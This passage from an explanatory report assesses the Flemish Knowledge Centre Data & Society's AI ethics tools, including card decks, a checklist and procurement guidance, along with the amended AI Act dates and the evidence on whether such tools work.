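4. For 25 minutes, they work out that idea on a template, and use another card set, the Tarot Cards of Tech, to consider the ethics.

The first step is sensible, as it keeps people from starting with a technology and looking for a use. But the ethics comes too late. The group has already chosen its favourite idea before anyone picks up a tarot card, and neither axis of the grid measures harm. An easy, new idea could be chosen even if it was unfair to people without a computer. Adding a third question to step 3, about who might be worse off, would take a few minutes.

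### Buying a system instead of building one

Most towns and schools buy their AI, so they need tools for procurement. The closest the centre has documented is *Responsible AI in Flemish Education*. Kenniscentrum Digisprong and Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij based it on interviews with six experts and workshops about products including Smartschool and Microsoft's Reading Progress, and consulted an advisory board from across Flemish education. It sets out six steps for schools and developers: define the goal, ask whether AI is the best means (a question missing from the 2020 checklist), apply values and law, involve everyone concerned, share responsibility, and assess the system regularly.

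A school has to take the third step before it buys a product, because if it finds a problem afterwards, it may be unable to change the product or may have to pay for changes it hadn't budgeted for. The school should write its criteria before it talks to the supplier, read the technical documentation and privacy conditions, and conclude service and data processing agreements. It also has to arrange human oversight and plan for becoming dependent on the supplier. The paper recommends reviewing the product at set times, for example before the Flemish school year starts on 1 September. It contains no model contract clauses or method for scoring bids, so a purchasing officer would have to write those.

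A developer can answer most of the 2020 checklist by looking at its own work, but a buyer has to get the same information from a vendor who wants to make the sale. The questions in the middle column adapt the checklist's prompts to the town's assistant.

| What a developer asks itself | What the town can ask the supplier | What the town must settle itself |
|---|---|---|
| Could the system be inaccurate? | How often was it wrong, on what questions, and may we test it on ours? | Which errors are tolerable |
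| Who can access users' data? | Which of your staff and subcontractors can read the chats, and do you train models on them? | How long to keep the chats |
| What will we do after an attack or unexpected behaviour? | How quickly will you tell us, and can we switch the assistant off ourselves? | Who answers residents while it is off |
| Can we measure its environmental impact? | How much energy do a thousand chats use, and how did you measure it? | Whether a better search page would do |
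| Which trade-offs did we make? | When the assistant is unsure, does it answer or decline? | Which of the two residents need |

A supplier may refuse to answer, and a small town can't put much pressure on it. The education paper suggests a partial remedy, a network through which the many schools that use the same applications and look for solutions to the same problems can share what they learn. Towns could do the same and send a supplier one list of questions on behalf of, say, thirty buyers.

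For a full assessment of a product, the paper refers schools to the expert group's ALTAI list and the AI Act. No impact-assessment form from the centre itself is documented, but another brAInfood sheet, *Hoe is de AI-levenscyclus gereguleerd?* (Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, 2024), explains where such assessments fit. It sorts a developer's legal duties into design, development and deployment, and places the data protection impact assessment in development. This is late for a team that trains its system on personal data, because it would already have collected the data during design.

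### What the AI Act adds

The January 2024 sheet appeared before the final text of the AI Act, which the EU has since amended. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI embedded in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

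An organisation therefore has to find out which rules apply to each of its systems. The town's assistant only answers questions and books appointments, so it is probably not high-risk, but the duty to tell residents that they are dealing with AI already applies. If the town also used software to select job applicants, that system would fall under the high-risk rules from December 2027. Europa decentraal's *Impactanalyse AI Verordening* (2025) notes that public bodies that use high-risk AI must also assess its effect on fundamental rights and register the use in a European database. The 2020 checklist can't help an organisation classify its systems, since it predates the Act by four years and has no question about risk categories.

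The tools do overlap with the law in places. The Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, according to the European Commission's page *Article 14*. This requirement is closer to the expert group's three models than to the checklist's single rule. A team that has recorded its trade-offs, as the accountability prompt suggests, will also find it easier to write the risk management file and technical documentation that the Act requires from providers of high-risk systems.

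But using the tools does not establish compliance. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider needs a conformity assessment, a formal check against the AI Act's requirements, which an outside body must carry out for some systems. A completed checklist, an ALLY roadmap or notes from a card session cannot replace this assessment. The postponement does not affect privacy law either. If the town's recruitment software needs a data protection impact assessment, the town has to complete it before processing the first application.

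## How were the tools received, and is there evidence that they work?

There is some evidence that the centre's tools have been reused, and a little about what users thought of them. None of it shows that an organisation changed, delayed or dropped an AI system because of the tools. Reuse, users' opinions and changed practice each need separate evidence, because an organisation may copy a tool without using it, and a team may enjoy a card session and then work as before.

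### Reuse of the centre's tools

The clearest case of reuse is the amai! card game, which is not one of the ethics tools. The centre developed it in Dutch with Brightlab, Scivil, AI Vlaanderen, the game developer Pilipili Games and the graphics agency Buro Knal. ADAPT, an Irish research centre for digital technology, then worked with Scivil to translate it into English. The game shares its name with the Flemish science communication programme about AI and is for two to five players aged eight and over. Players collect cards and race to build an AI application, such as a smart refrigerator, a nutrition coach or a waste-sorting aid, without letting the system crash. Some applications come from ideas that citizens sent to the amai! website. ADAPT also offers blank cards for players who have their own idea for an application.

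Translating the game takes more commitment than mentioning it in a list, so someone in Ireland evidently thought it was worth having. But we can't infer much about the ethics tools from the game's success, because players win by being the first to finish an AI system, whereas VUB says the centre made the GenAI Blind Spots cards to encourage teams to pause and reflect.

Researchers elsewhere list the centre's card sets and its bias form in the two academic papers mentioned earlier, though they may not have tried them. Silva, Moreira and colleagues (2025) compiled a much larger inventory in *Evaluation of AI Ethics Tools in Language Models*, gathering 213 tools released up to July 2023 and adding another 75 by March 2025. They included the American deck, *AI Blindspot*, and a Dutch tool from Utrecht University, De Ethische Data Assistent, but nothing by the centre. They searched mainly in academic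 databases and journals, with English keywords, so they could easily have missed cards on a Flemish website.

No source gives figures for downloads, printed card sales or session attendance. Download figures would be weak evidence of use, because many people save a file and never open it. Sales of the printed GenAI Blind Spots set would be more informative, since someone who pays €10 for cards that are free online probably intends to use them.

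### The 2023 evaluation

The Flemish government paid for an evaluation of its AI plan, and Technopolis published the evaluation in September 2023. The evaluators looked mainly at the plan's research strand and how it worked with the others, and gave less attention to the strand that included the centre.

Van der Graaf and colleagues' interviewees were positive about the centre, the Flemish AI Academy and the amai! programme. The evaluators concluded that all three had made progress towards their shared goals of raising public awareness, extending professionals' knowledge and offering guidance on legal and ethical questions. They said it was unclear how much the three had improved citizens' awareness or professionals' knowledge, a question outside the evaluation's scope.

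The interviewees' praise is weak evidence about the tools, because the management summary doesn't give the number of people who commented on the centre or indicate whether any of them had used its tools. An official can value the centre's advice without having used its cards. The evaluation also came too early to cover ALLY or the GenAI Blind Spots cards.

The evaluators might have been able to say more if the government had set measurable targets. They found that the plan as a whole had no concrete objectives with indicators and target values, and that its goals were broad enough to reach fairly easily. Its overall aim was to "give an impulse" to digitalisation and the adoption of AI, which they pointed out is not really a result. The research strand had one numerical goal, to involve at least 50 per cent more unique participants in publicly funded projects in 2023 than in 2019, and the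 evaluators reported that the programme had comfortably met it. They also reported that the business strand had reached several thousand companies. Their summary has no comparable figure for the centre.

They recommended one or two indicators for the whole plan, to which every strand should contribute, such as the percentage of companies that use at least one AI technology. That percentage would be a bad way to judge the centre. If a company worked through the AI Blindspots cards and decided not to buy recruitment software, the cards would have worked, but the company might count as a failure. A better indicator would be the number of teams that changed, postponed or cancelled something after using a tool, with their reasons.

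Van der Graaf and colleagues also criticised how little the strands interacted. Each had its own organisations, funding and objectives, and contact between them was mostly ad hoc. The centre had a separate steering group with largely the same members as the main one, which the evaluators considered inefficient. The limited contact matters for the ethics tools because companies that received AI coaching or subsidies through the business strand were obvious users for them. Many were presumably still planning their projects, when a card about purpose or data could have influenced their decisions. The evaluators proposed a single point of contact to refer companies to the right part of the plan.

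### Trials of comparable tools

Studies of other ethics tools offer indirect evidence. In *Responsible AI in Media Organizations*, Harbers, Horsman and colleagues (2025) report four case studies at three Dutch media organisations. In each study, an organisation used an ethics tool to improve the design, development or deployment of one AI application.

They found that making a tool available was not enough. Somebody had to select a tool for the specific problem, adapt it, or even develop part of it. The organisation also needed some awareness of AI ethics, knowledge of ways to reduce harm, and governance that supported responsible AI. The study covers four cases, so it can't establish how often such tools succeed. The abstract does not name the tools, so the study is not evidence about the centre's own.

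The trials probably belong to a project described on Utrecht University's *Designing Responsible AI for Media Applications* page. The project's partners include the Dutch broadcasters NPO, VPRO and RTL, and it covers recommendation systems that offer viewers diverse content, speech recognition that works for all kinds of Dutch speakers, and software that supports production teams. This variety helps explain why the tools needed adapting. A general card about representative data would give a team little more than a starting point, because a team working on speech recognition has to ask whose accents the system recognises poorly, while a team working on recommendations has to ask which programmes viewers never see.

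If these findings apply to Flanders, they suggest that the centre's more labour-intensive services work better than its downloads. ALLY deals with governance, and the learning track for municipalities lets employees discuss how a tool fits their own project. A small firm that only downloads the cards must adapt them on its own.

Silva and colleagues tested tools with developers of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They chose four questionnaires or forms from their 213 tools. One was ALTAI, the European expert group's assessment list, which covers the same seven requirements as the centre's one-page checklist. In a pilot, three developers of a Brazilian model called CAPIVARA went through all four tools in interviews and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers then tested the two best-rated tools with 11 developers of four other models, 10 of whom completed the final questionnaire.

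| Tool | Questions or fields | Interview time in the pilot | Average score, pilot | Average score, main round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms Modeling (Microsoft) | 94 | 4 hours | 4.67 | 3.6 |
| Model Cards | 25 | 2 hours | 4.33 | 4.1 |
| FactSheets | 119 | 2 hours | 3.67 | – |
| ALTAI | 142 | 3 hours | 2 | – |

The developers found ALTAI hard to read. It contained terms they did not know, and its glossary did not always help. Its length was probably not the main problem, because the pilot group found Harms Modeling easy to use even though it took the longest. The centre chose to keep its own checklist short, but if that checklist is easier to use than ALTAI, its plainer wording may be a bigger reason than its brevity.

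Three people are a tiny sample, though, and they belonged to the same research hub as the researchers. They also tried Harms Modeling last, after hours of practice with the other tools. The developers in the main round, who had no such connection, liked the tool less. One of them called it very general and said it ended up evaluating the technology instead of the model.

None of the ten had assessed the ethics of their model before the interviews, so the tools got them to do so for the first time. When asked whether they would really use their preferred tool again, three said yes, five said maybe and two said no. Even this lukewarm response came under favourable conditions. The researchers read out the questions in 35 sessions of about an hour and spent roughly two hours writing up each one, which a company would have to do itself.

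The developers of each model discussed the questions and agreed on answers, then filled in the final questionnaire separately. In three of the four groups, they disagreed about many of the risks. For example, one developer in a pair thought their model risked producing toxic language, and the other did not. A facilitator who writes down only the group's conclusion in a card session could miss such a disagreement, but could find it by asking each participant for a written answer afterwards.

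The study is less clear about whether general tools miss local problems. Silva and colleagues conclude that the tools did not help to identify harms specific to Portuguese, yet seven of the ten developers in the main round said one of the two tools best addressed poor representation of Brazilian culture. It is safer to conclude that the tools had no questions about matters such as slang, accents and regional expressions, and that some developers thought of cultural problems anyway. Flemish users of general tools might also have to think of problems with their own dialects unprompted.

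The test included no card decks. The researchers excluded tools that suit only the earlier stages of a project, and tools meant for group workshops. But the pilot developers' comments support using cards early. They said it was often not feasible to change a finished model without losing performance, and that they would have liked other tools for the earlier stages.

Like the Flemish evaluation, the study measured people's opinions, not their later actions. The centre could test its own tools more directly through the municipal learning track. It could take twenty towns that were planning to buy an AI system, randomly choose ten to have a card session immediately, and give the other ten a session six months later. It would compare the two groups' decisions before the second group's session. With so few towns, only a large difference would be convincing. If eight towns in the first group and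 two in the second changed their plans, the difference would be unlikely to be chance, but a difference of five to three easily could be.

### Do the usual criticisms apply?

Critics often object that toolkits treat ethics as a job for technical staff. Wong and colleagues analysed 27 toolkits and, according to a summary by Silva and colleagues, recommended more support for the non-technical side of the work and for engaging people without a technical background. The centre's tools already provide much of this support. People who have never written software can use both card sets, and ALLY is about responsibilities and procedures.

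Wong and colleagues also wanted toolkits to treat ethics as a problem for collective action, and the centre's tools are weaker in this respect. If an employee finds a serious problem during a card session, her manager may still want to go ahead. The cards give her a good question to ask but no protection or authority. An organisation could use ALLY to decide in advance who hears such objections, if its managers are willing.

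A related complaint is that the tools focus too narrowly on the system and its users. In *Decoding AI ethics*, Portegies, Hajri and colleagues (2025) analysed the content of 87 ethics tools, recording which principles each tool addressed, whether its approach was technological, socio-technical or societal, and who did the assessing. Some principles received far more attention than others, and only a few tools emphasised a societal approach. The abstract does not list the 87 tools, so it is unclear whether the centre's tools were among them.

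The complaint partly applies to the centre's tools. The checklist has prompts on society and the environment, and one group of GenAI cards covers wider effects, but participants usually work for the organisation using the tools. The MIT Media Lab version of the American deck attributes blind spots partly to structural inequalities in society, which no project team can remove. A team can still decide not to make them worse, and it is more likely to see how if it has spoken to the people affected.

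The criticism about self-assessment is harder to answer. Portegies and colleagues found that the tools relied heavily on it, which they say raises doubts about how objective and complete the results are. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in its summary of a study by Ayling and Chapman, warns that without robust oversight organisations may develop a "checklist mentality" and make only token gestures. Nothing in the centre's checklist prevents a manager from quickly ticking every prompt and then telling customers that the company has followed European ethics guidelines.

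Privacy does help the card sets, however, because employees are unlikely to admit to using chatbots without approval if an inspector will read the notes. An organisation could keep the discussion confidential but let an outsider check what it did as a result, such as whether it wrote the rules it promised or tested the software. This argument for privacy doesn't work for the checklist, because an organisation with good evidence for its answers has much less reason to hide them.

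Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, reports another worry, that practitioners adopt ready-made tools uncritically and stop thinking for themselves about ethics. The open questions on the GenAI cards make uncritical use harder, because a team can't answer them without describing its own work. But they may also give teams too little guidance. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, name overly abstract language, poor accessibility and insufficient practical guidance as common barriers to putting AI ethics into practice. The centre's tools are accessible, being free and available in Dutch and English, and their concrete examples make the language less abstract. The deck is weakest on practical guidance because it consists mainly of questions.

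Finally, the tools go out of date. The American makers went from nine topics to eleven in little more than a year, and the centre's 2020 checklist predates the AI Act. The centre has responded with a second edition of the AI Blindspots cards and a separate deck for generative AI, but the new deck came out more than three years after ChatGPT, when many office workers had already formed habits around using such systems.

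A card's example of a typical chatbot error may be out of date within a year, while a question about who might be harmed by a wrong decision will remain useful for decades. Owners of a printed deck can replace old examples with cases from their own work. ALLY's website is easier to keep current, as long as the centre and FARI keep adding to it.
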